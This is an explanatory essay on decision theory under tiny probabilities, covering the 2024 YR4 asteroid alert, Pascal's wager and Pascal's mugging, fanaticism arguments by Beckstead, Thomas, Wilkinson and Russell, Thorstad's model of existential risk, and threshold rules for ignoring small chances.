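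Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100 dollars. Moving house would cost 20,000 dollars, which is far too much, because its break-even probability is 1 in 50. Looking under the bed takes a dollar's worth of effort, and if there is a snake, a snake catcher will remove it for 200 dollars. If the look always finds the snake, the expected cost of looking is

1 + (1/10,000 × 200) = 1.02 dollars

which saves the family nearly 99 dollars. Looking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake is above about 1 in a million. Economists call the expected saving from finding something out before deciding the **value of information**.

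Information has value in this sense only if it arrives in time and could change what somebody does. If the family had no way to remove a snake and nowhere else to sleep, looking under the bed would only frighten them. If the probability of a monster is 1 in a quadrillion, even a dollar's worth of effort is too much, unless it helps the child sleep.

### The asteroid that might have hit the Earth

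On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid that had passed close to the Earth two days before. Astronomers soon put the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 1 in 2,000, according to *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA. The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was only about 20 metres across, but it damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured more than 1,500 people.

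For the first month, observatories tracked the asteroid largely as routine. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) had to issue a warning once the chance of an impact passed 1 percent, and it did so on 29 January 2025, when the chance was 1.3 percent. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids*, this was the first asteroid to meet the criteria since the UN resolution on the subject in 2015, and the UN's space office notified every member state.

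A second body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), considers whether to send a spacecraft. It met on 31 January and decided it was too early for immediate action. On 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6 percent, it said it was still too early to recommend specific missions and kept monitoring.

| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05 percent | Routine tracking |
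| 29 January 2025 | 1.3 percent | International warning |
| 5 February | 1.6 percent | More monitoring, no mission |
| 18 February | 3.1 percent | Observations with larger telescopes |
| 24 February | 0.004 percent | End of the alert |

The asteroid was moving away and fading, so astronomers needed ever larger telescopes to see it. A bright Moon also stopped new observations for about a week in February. In *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026) attribute the fall in the odds of impact to observations from the second half of the month, most of them made with some of the largest ground-based telescopes. On 24 February, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance of an impact at about 1 in 26,000.

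Why did the chance rise for weeks and then collapse? Imagine that astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and covers 1.3 percent of the line. Better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance of an impact rises to 3.2 percent, even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. Further observations shorten the line again, and this time the Earth is no longer on it. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall as an expected pattern. (The European agency's own estimate peaked at 2.8 percent.)

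An estimate of 3.1 percent implies a 96.9 percent chance that enough observations will rule out an impact, so the later drop doesn't show that astronomers had overestimated the danger. About 32 of every 33 asteroids with that estimate should miss, so a single miss can't test it. The estimate for the asteroid Apophis reached 2.7 percent in 2004 before astronomers ruled out that impact too. If both estimates were right, there was a 94 percent chance that both asteroids would miss.

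The response was also reasonable at the time. Suppose an impact would do $10 billion of damage, averaged over the cities, deserts and seas where the asteroid might land. At a 3.1 percent chance of impact, the expected loss is $310 million. That easily justifies some telescope time, but not an immediate billion-dollar mission. Waiting would have been a mistake, because the asteroid was about to disappear from view until 2028. *2024 YR4* (2026), a study of older images that might show the asteroid, explains that 2028 would have been too late to prepare a mission to deflect it.

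The danger to the Moon lasted longer. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still gave a 1.7 percent chance of a lunar impact in 2032, and the figure later rose to 4.3 percent. Such an impact could have thrown debris at satellites (*The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, 2025). In February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope found the asteroid again when no other telescope could see it, and NASA (2026) used the new observations to rule out the lunar impact. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives its diameter as about 61 metres and reports that it can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

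Astronomers could calculate these probabilities from a measured orbit, and a few more nights of observation could settle the question. Most speculative dangers are harder to check, so the case for acting on them depends much more on the first rough estimate.

### Large stakes and tiny probabilities

People sometimes dismiss a warning about a huge harm by comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to believe in God. Yudkowsky criticised this comparison in a 2009 essay, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. He argued that Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and other equally unlikely gods might punish the same belief, not because the reward is large.

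His main example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Its supporters say it might give someone a thousand more years of life. A sceptic may have good reasons to think it will never work, but the size of the possible benefit is not one of them. Large stakes alone don't make a choice a Pascal's wager, just as an expensive house doesn't make fire insurance one.

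In a later comment, Yudkowsky wrote, "*PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*." A critic replied that any version of the wager with a finite reward needs a high enough probability to work, so someone making the argument may simply supply one, such as an absurdly high starting estimate of 1 in 2,000 combined with a huge effect. This is a fair warning. A probability of 1 in 2,000 is well within the range that people act on, but only if there is some reason to believe it.

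The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes a case for caution about AI that does not depend on tiny probabilities. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he argues as follows:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1 percent chance that this will happen within five years.
2. We can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long.
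3. Even if progress is slower, people might gradually lose control of their future.
4. We should not neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or loss of control, and even a 1 percent chance of such a technology within a decade counts as one.
5. So the risk from AI calls for urgent research and precautions.

One reader objects that superintelligence is far less than 1 percent likely in any given decade, and that current language models are not a step towards it. Chappell answers that superintelligence is more likely in a decade when AI has surprised almost everyone and some experts expect it soon. He adds that he is claiming only a credible chance. Another reader starts with a 25 percent chance over the next century, which averages 2.5 percent a decade, and still gets 0.5 percent a decade after dividing by five to be cautious.

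The first reader's stronger objection is that even a 1 percent chance would not justify more work on AI safety. He says that companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. Chappell replies that he doesn't know enough about safety research to judge.

Suppose superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade and, if it does, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. By the break-even formula, on the earlier assumptions, a billion-dollar programme is worthwhile if it removes more than 1/1,600 of that risk. A safety programme might well do so, but Chappell's premises don't show that any programme would. They make a better case for research than for expensive precautions, because research could also reveal whether the precautions would work.

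### Thorstad's challenge

The billion-dollar calculation counted only people alive today. Many philosophers think the greatest loss in human extinction would be the later generations who would never live. This view leads to the claim that the best ways of reducing such risks are astronomically valuable, which Thorstad calls the **astronomical value thesis**. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to argue that people who think the risk is very high have less reason to accept this thesis.

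Suppose every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century has the same probability p of ending in extinction. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century. The expected value of the world is then

V = v(1 − p) + v(1 − p)² + v(1 − p)³ + … = v(1 − p)/p

If the risk is 20 percent a century, V is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1 percent, V is worth 999.

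Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of the risk in this century and has no effect on later ones.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by fp.
2. Survival is worth this century plus the future after it, or v + V.
3. Since V = v(1 − p)/p, this adds up to v/p.
4. The action therefore gains fp × v/p = fv.

The probability p has cancelled out. Halving the risk gains half a century whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. When the risk is higher, the action reduces the chance of extinction by more, but the future it saves will probably be shorter, and these two effects offset each other exactly. The break-even formula treated the loss L as fixed, but here the loss is v/p, which shrinks as p grows.

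The gain from reducing this century's risk can never exceed the value of one century, however long humanity might last. An action that removes a trillionth of the risk gains a trillionth of a century. With 8 billion people alive throughout, that is about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more. But a billion dollars that halved the risk would be very well spent, because it would gain half a century of human existence. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable, but disputes that its value is astronomical.

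The result depends on value and risk staying constant and on the action affecting only one century. The table shows the value of a 10 percent cut in risk under other assumptions, as a multiple of the present century's value.

| Assumption | Risk now 20 percent a century | Risk now 2 percent a century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value and risk | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The cut applies to every future century | 0.6 | 5.6 |
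| The value of a century grows steadily | 0.5 | 5 |
| The value grows with the square of time | 4.5 | 495 |
| The risk falls to 0.1 percent after two centuries | 16 | 2 |

If value grows over time, the gain from reducing the risk can be very large, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. The gain is also smaller for pessimists when the cut is measured in percentage points. Removing one point from a 20 percent risk gains 0.05 centuries, compared with 0.5 centuries for a 2 percent risk.

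Reducing a high risk is more valuable than reducing a low one only in the last row. The assumption there, which Thorstad calls the **time of perils** hypothesis, is that humanity is in great danger now but will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. The result depends on the dangerous period being short. If a 20 percent risk lasts for 20 centuries instead of two, the gain falls from 16 centuries to 0.4. Thorstad compares this to someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for a weekend, he should do everything he can to survive it. If it lasts for a year, he has almost no chance of surviving and would do better to enjoy the time he has left.

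Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds that they say little about how wisdom would make humanity hundreds of times safer. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has a model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas pessimists worry mostly about new technology. He also objects that real governments may not spend the best amount on safety. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI will end the dangerous period.

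These are good reasons not to take the time of perils for granted. But a constant 20 percent risk forever is also a strong, unproven assumption. Someone who thinks the hypothesis in the last row has a 10 percent chance of being true, and otherwise accepts the constant model, should value the 10 percent cut at about 1.7 centuries, most of which comes from the hypothesis they think is probably false.

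Now suppose he gives a credence of only 1 in a million to a future in which the risk falls, after two centuries, to 1 in a billion per century. That possibility alone adds another 16 centuries to the value of the cut, so his decision depends almost entirely on a future he is almost certain will never happen.

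## Do enormous stakes make every possibility matter?

If large enough stakes can make up for any low probability, nobody can dismiss a threat merely because it is improbable. Even the monster under the bed would deserve attention if somebody claimed it could hurt enough children. The best-known argument of this kind is Pascal's wager, which is about belief in God.

### Pascal's wager

In notes published in 1670, after his death, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that someone who can't tell whether God exists should bet that he does. Decision theorists set out the bet as a table of utilities, where p is the probability that God exists and c is the value of the pleasures a believer gives up.

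| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | ∞ | −c |
| Don't believe | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of believing is

p × ∞ + (1 − p) × (−c) = ∞

This is infinite for every p above zero. Evidence against God makes no difference unless it shows that his existence is completely impossible.

Denis Diderot objected in the eighteenth century that an imam could argue the same way. The table has a column for only one god, but there are many others. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007) adds a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If Professor God has any chance of existing, disbelief has an infinite expected utility too. This is true even if Professor God is far less likely than the God of the Bible, because a millionth of infinity is as large as half of it.

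The philosopher Alan Hájek found that the wager fails even with one god. If someone tosses a coin and becomes a believer only if it lands heads, he has half the believer's chance of heaven, but half of an infinite expected utility is still infinite. The same is true if he decides to believe only if he wins the lottery. Even going out for a beer has the same infinite expected utility as a life of prayer, because the drinker has some chance of ending the evening as a believer.

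The wager's defenders can repair it by comparing the chances of heaven directly. Leaving aside the sacrifices belief requires, the believer does at least as well as the coin tosser however the coin lands, and does better if God exists and it lands tails. For this reason, Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, deny that all chances of an infinite reward are equally good. But if the option with the greater chance of heaven is always better, any increase in that chance, however small, is worth giving up everything on earth.

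### The mugger who forgot his gun

In his post, Yudkowsky replaces infinity in the argument with a huge finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if refused. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

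Yudkowsky chose this number because it is very large but takes only a few symbols to write. One popular way of setting a starting credence favours simple hypotheses by halving the credence for each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's shortest description. A mugger can therefore threaten vastly more victims with a story that is only slightly more complicated. A person would dismiss the story and keep the five dollars, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that actually chose by this calculation.

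Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, but Pascal thinks this much less likely, because he doubts that the man has so much money. So the mugger claims magical powers instead, and the calculation goes as follows:

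1. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal.
2. His credence that the mugger has the powers and would use them to keep any promise, however generous, is 1 in 10 quadrillion.
3. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days.
4. The expected gain from the promise is 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 days.
5. After subtracting the day that the wallet is worth, Pascal expects to gain 99 days.

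Pascal thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he puts no limit on how good a life can be. He can't find a mistake in the arithmetic, so he hands over his wallet.

### Why the usual replies fail

Bostrom's Pascal says that he has begun to doubt whether infinite values make sense. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite", which answers both that doubt and Hájek's objection. If Pascal tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, his expected gain drops from 99 days to 49.5, so paying outright is clearly better.

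The many-gods objection still applies, but in a weaker form. Some other magician might reward people who refuse to pay muggers. If that were exactly as likely, and the reward exactly as large, the two possibilities would cancel out. But if it is 1 percent less likely, the mugger can promise 100,000 quadrillion days, and the 1 percent difference alone is worth 100 days to Pascal. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. This seems a weak reply when the person is a mugger, but the argument needs only a very slight difference in likelihood.

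The argument works just as well for threats. Suppose the mugger threatens to cause 1,000 quadrillion days of misery, each as bad as a happy day is good, and paying him would certainly prevent it. By the break-even formula, Pascal should pay if his credence in the threat is above 1 in 1,000 quadrillion. His credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is 100 times that threshold.

An older brother could therefore tell his sister that unless she gives him her pudding, the monster under her bed will torment a quadrillion quadrillion children. Even if she gives this a chance of 1 in a quadrillion, the expected number of victims is a quadrillion. A lifetime of lost puddings is trivial compared with that many children, so she can't justify refusing by this reasoning just because he will be back tomorrow if she gives in once, although that is an excellent reason to refuse an ordinary blackmailer.

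Few real warnings are like the mugger's. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks. Pascal's credence in the mugger is 10 billion times smaller than that.

### Believing larger claims less

Pascal was right to trust the promise of 20,000 livres less than the promise of 100. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promises grew, no promise could persuade him just by being large. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion days has an expected value of 100 days if his credence is 1 in 10 quadrillion, but only a millionth of a day if it is 1 in a billion quadrillion. It is hard to find a reason for his credence to fall that fast, other than that it would let him keep his wallet.

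The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose that one person really does hold the lives of N others in his hands. Almost everybody in that situation is one of the N, and only one of them is the person who decides. So someone who seems to be that person should multiply his credence by about 1/N. This reduction is known as the **leverage penalty**. If q is his credence in the rest of the mugger's story, the expected number of deaths is

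N × (1/N) × q = q

The number of victims cancels out, so the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people. If q is 1 in 10 quadrillion and a life is worth 10 million dollars, the threat justifies paying at most a billionth of a dollar.

Yudkowsky discussed a problem with this reply in a 2013 essay, *Pascal's Muggle*. The penalty protects against liars, but it can be so large that no evidence would overcome it, even if the claim were true. Suppose the mugger claims to have power over 10¹⁰⁰ lives and then tears a hole in the sky to prove it. That sight might be a trillion times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he isn't, but it would raise a credence of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only to 10⁻⁸⁸. A witness can't hope for much better evidence, because he is always more likely to be dreaming than to be seeing real proof. Anyone who applied the penalty would also have to reject a well-tested theory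 of physics if it implied that people could affect that many others.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different correction in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He treats an estimate of how much good an action would do as a measurement that may be badly wrong, and combines it with what we already know about similar actions. Suppose that the values of such actions follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. If an estimate x has a typical error of e, also on a bell curve, Bayes' rule gives

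adjusted estimate = x / (1 + e²)

For an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000, this is

1,000 / (1 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.001

| Estimate | Typical error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 |

When the error grows with the estimate, a more extravagant claim counts for less. The estimate in the last row is as large as the one in the third, but its error is far smaller, so the adjustment only halves it. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore penalises error rather than high stakes as such. It reduces astronomers' figures for an asteroid only a little, but reduces a stranger's figures for his magic powers to almost nothing.

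However, the result depends heavily on the bell curve. On this curve, the chance that an action is worth more than 10 is about 1 in 10²³, so Pascal has all but ruled out the mugger's promise before he hears it. If he keeps the curve but also reserves a credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion for magicians who keep their promises, his expected gain is 99 days again. Bell curves also describe some kinds of harm poorly. A few of the largest wars have caused most of the deaths in war, which would hardly ever happen if death tolls followed a bell curve. Karnofsky's method is sensible for comparing charities because we know roughly how much good they usually do. But Pascal can't use it to work out how unlikely he should consider a good or a harm vastly greater than anything on record.

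Some muggings don't need magic. In the philosopher Dylan Balfour's sequel, *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a quiet pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He relies on plausible claims about humanity's long future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. A sceptic can't dismiss this as easily as a visit from a magician, since nobody can be sure that a small action won't have large effects. (He can still ask why buying the pint should help the future rather than harm it.)

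### Fanaticism

Perhaps we should trust the calculation and conclude that Pascal was right to pay. **Fanaticism** is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good, and likewise for harms. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) begins with a choice that almost everybody would accept. Kayla has a slight cough, which is probably an allergy but might be Covid. She stays away from her mother's birthday party to protect her grandfather, even though this will probably make no difference.

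Fanatics would make the same kind of choice at any odds. Russell cites a 2003 argument by Bostrom that our region of the universe could hold 10²³ people. Bostrom concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a million million million million would be better than saving 100,000 lives. Choosing the lower risk would almost certainly mean losing those lives without preventing an extinction.

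Beckstead and Thomas show that this view is surprisingly hard to avoid. In their story, God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that is slightly less likely to work. In a version with round numbers, each trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.99.

| Trades | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
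|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00004 |
| 3,500 | 10³⁵⁰⁰ | 0.0000000000000005 |

The argument runs as follows:

1. Each ticket is better than the one before, because ten times as much happy life is worth a 1 percent cut in the chance of getting it.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
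3. So the last ticket is better than the first.
4. The devil can go on until the chance is as small as he likes, and he could have begun with any prize.
5. So any certain good is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

After 1,000 trades the dying man has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of living past tonight. After 3,500 the chance is about 1 in 2 quadrillion. In the original story the chance falls by only 0.1 percent with each trade, and after 50,000 trades it is less than 1 in 10²¹.

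The argument also works for harms. A 99 percent chance of ten years of misery is worse than one certain year, and a 98 percent chance of 100 years is worse still. If this pattern continues, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of enough misery is worse than the certain year. Someone who accepts every step should therefore take the year of misery to remove that chance.

### Three ways to answer the devil

Nobody can consistently reject step 5 and accept the other steps, so the dying man has three options. He can be a fanatic (Beckstead and Thomas say "reckless") and accept the last ticket. He can be **timid** and refuse one of the trades. Or he can give up step 2, which philosophers call **transitivity**.

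Timidity seems less like common sense once he has to say which trade to refuse. At some point he must turn down any number of years, not just ten times as many, to avoid a 1 percent cut in his chances. Suppose he takes this attitude to saving lives, and thinks a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people is at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas ask him to imagine a raffle in which a golden ticket, with a 10 percent chance of being drawn, starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, except that in one run out of 100 it jams and saves only 999.

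That is obviously a better machine. The next one saves 100,000 people, or 998 if it jams, and after 1,000 improvements it saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it jams. The last machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an enormous number, which the timid man thinks is no better than the original. So he must object to at least one of the improvements, even though each saves ten times as many people in the likely case and only one fewer in the unlikely case.

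Timidity about harms is stranger than timidity about benefits. At some point, someone who is timid about harms would accept a trillion times as much suffering to make it slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially hard to believe.

If the dying man gives up transitivity, he can prefer each ticket to the one before and still prefer the first to the last. But the devil can exploit this by offering, after the last trade, to sell back the first ticket for a dollar. The man agrees and ends up with his original ticket and one dollar less, and the trading can begin again. He could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but then he would be turning down a ticket he thinks is better than his own. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, but they think it fair to take the option more seriously because the other two also have problems.

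### The St Petersburg game

Fanaticism has a further cost, which comes from a gambling problem that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He wins 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. His expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The player should apparently pay any price to play, although half the time he will win only 2 ducats. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered in the St Petersburg academy's journal in 1738 that an extra ducat is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. This solves the puzzle for prizes of money, but it returns if the prizes are amounts of utility and utility has no upper limit.

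Suppose a woman has played this version and won 1,024 units. A fresh game has infinite expected utility, so she would gladly trade her winnings for another try, however much she had won. So she prefers an unplayed game to every possible result of the one she played, even though the two games were identical before she started. Now suppose a rival casino always pays one unit more. Its game is clearly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so comparing expected utilities can't explain why.

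Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics face this problem even if they never calculate an expected utility. A fanatic can start with any prize and find a second one so large that he prefers a 1/2 chance of it to getting the first for certain. He can then find a third so large that he prefers a 1/4 chance of it to getting the second for certain, and so on. By his own standards, a game that offers all these prizes at these chances is better than anything it can pay out. To avoid this conclusion, he would have to deny that if one option is certain to turn out at least as well as another, it is at least as good.

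A fanatic also can't keep infinity out of his decisions, as Bostrom's Pascal hoped to. If he prefers a tiny chance of some very long life to any certain good, he must also prefer the same chance of an endless life, which brings back Pascal's wager. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure that nobody can ever create infinite value. It can spend its resources on an excellent but finite utopia or on research into creating an infinite one. Fanatics would choose the research and continue despite repeated failures, because they would never be completely certain that it was hopeless.

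Such people might behave normally today. They would still want to prevent disasters, because a flourishing civilisation probably has the best chance of finding infinite value, if there is any to find. But their reasons would be peculiar. A fanatic might avoid cigarettes mainly to stay alive until somebody invents a way to live for ever, and treat lung cancer as a minor consideration.

Being fairly sure that fanaticism is false may not be enough to escape it. Suppose a woman is 99.9999 percent sure that there is a limit to how good or bad things can be, and gives the rest of her credence to a moral theory with no limit. If she weights the utilities from each theory by her credence in that theory and adds them up, the total has no limit either. The theory she hardly believes will then dominate her choices whenever the stakes are high enough. She could avoid this by following only the theory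 she finds most likely, but then she would ignore even a theory she thought 49 percent likely to be true.

### What happened in ancient Egypt

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts that fanaticism sounds absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his reasons, as the forum post *Summary* explains, is that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes prefer a minuscule good to an astronomical one because the minuscule good is more likely, by an amount too small for anyone to notice.

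He also argues that they must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as the lives of ancient Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar argument about distant galaxies. To see how the Egyptian version works, suppose a herb has a 9.9 percent chance of curing a deadly disease. If it cures the disease, it saved 1,000 Egyptians long ago. Doctors today can give a million patients either the herb or a drug that has a 0.1 percent chance of working, works only if the herb doesn't, and would save just 1,000 of them.

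| | Herb works (9.9%) | Drug works (0.1%) | Neither works (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptians saved | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total saved if doctors use the herb | 1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total saved if doctors use the drug | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The doctors should obviously use the herb, which is more likely to work and would save more people. But over all of history, the drug gives a 10 percent chance that the total is 1,000, and the herb gives a 9.9 percent chance that it is 1,001,000. The timid man from the raffle thinks the drug's prospect is at least as good as the herb's, so if he counts the Egyptians, he has no reason to prefer the herb.

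He could reply that doctors should count only the patients they can help. That reply is natural, but it means judging an action by the difference it makes rather than by how well things go overall, and philosophers have found problems with that approach too.

Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know less about than Egypt. Russell sets it out roughly like this:

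1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then there is some long shot at an enormous good that is no better than a modest good for certain.
2. Now include the unknown amount of happiness in the ancient Indus Valley. If it could have been extremely high or extremely low, the sure good hardly changes the chance of reaching any given total. The long shot can then do better, making every level of total value at least as likely and some levels more likely. So the long shot is better.
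3. If archaeologists found out exactly how happy the valley was, this uncertainty would disappear, and the long shot would again be no better, whatever they had found.
4. So anyone who rejects fanaticism must prefer the long shot today while knowing that they would stop preferring it whatever the archaeologists discovered.

Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism itself. If every possible discovery would lead to the same judgement, why wait for the excavation?

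### Russell's criticism

Russell replies that fanatics do the same thing. Suppose a fanatic can play one of two separate St Petersburg games, and the second always pays one unit more than the first would for the same tosses. She prefers the second. But if she learned what the second game would pay, she would prefer to play the first, whatever the amount, because it would be finite. She knows this in advance. So Wilkinson can't use the principle that we should judge now as we know we would after learning more, because fanatics have to reject it.

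The principle that distant events shouldn't matter also has a problem. Russell adapts a proof about three lotteries, W, X and Y, whose prizes are numbers of happy lives. W is the ordinary St Petersburg game. X and Y depend on the same tosses as W and on one bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap prizes.

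| First heads on toss | W | X and Y, bonus heads | X and Y, bonus tails | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 and 7 | 7 and 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 and 15 | 15 and 1 | 16 |

Taken alone, X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same chances with one more life in each prize, so W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. If distant events don't matter, then having W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than having X here and Y there. But the total of X and Y, shown in the last column, is always twice W, so the two arrangements create the same number of lives however the coins land.

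This discredits the argument about the herb only if the principle also fails when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and Russell's proof needs infinitely many. A fanatic could compare the principle to the rule that the order in which we add numbers doesn't matter, which always holds for a grocery bill but can fail for an infinite sum. Russell grants that the principle is consistent when restricted to finitely many outcomes and that, with some other plausible assumptions, this restricted version supports fanaticism. But he can't see a reason to believe it that wouldn't also support the unrestricted principle, which is false if only the number of happy lives matters.

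Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, argues that the premises of the Egyptian argument can be justified despite such objections. Russell claims to have refuted only two arguments for fanaticism, not fanaticism itself. He thinks every consistent view of these cases is very strange, and that it is too early to be confident in any of these views.

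## Can very small probabilities simply be ignored?

Pascal could have told the mugger that he treats a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion as zero. Someone who follows a **threshold rule** does this for every probability below a chosen level, then picks the option with the highest expected utility. People have defended such rules for three centuries, at first in response to the St Petersburg game and more recently in response to the mugger.

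### From Bernoulli to Monton

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, proposed a threshold rule in 1714. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they offer a great deal (quoted in Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022). He didn't say how improbable they had to be.

The French naturalist Buffon set the threshold for ignoring a probability at 1 in 10,000. He reckoned that this was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. With this threshold, the St Petersburg game is worth only 13 ducats. The chance that the first heads comes on the thirteenth toss is 1 in 8,192, and the chance that it comes on the fourteenth is 1 in 16,384, so only the first 13 prizes count. Each adds one ducat to the game's expected value.

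Buffon's contemporary Condorcet preferred a threshold of 1 in 144,768. This was the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day, and he thought nobody would worry about it. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel proposed several thresholds. For one person he suggested about one in a million, roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in traffic, since people would think a man mad if he stayed indoors to avoid it. For events that could happen to anyone on Earth he suggested 1 in a quadrillion, because billions of people are exposed to them.

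Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to bother with. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tolerates drug residues in meat if they add no more than one in a million to a consumer's lifetime risk of cancer. *Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) reports that thresholds proposed elsewhere range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion.

An undetectable harm can kill as many people as a detectable one, which is a problem for writers who would ignore any harm that nobody could detect afterwards. Suppose a chemical kills 5 of every 1,000 people exposed to it. If it causes a disease that nothing else causes, doctors can identify all five victims. If it causes a disease that already kills 100 in every 1,000, the five extra deaths can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

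The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived Bernoulli's idea. Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore tiny probabilities, and Monton argued in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that a rational person must ignore them. Monton objects that people who maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door".

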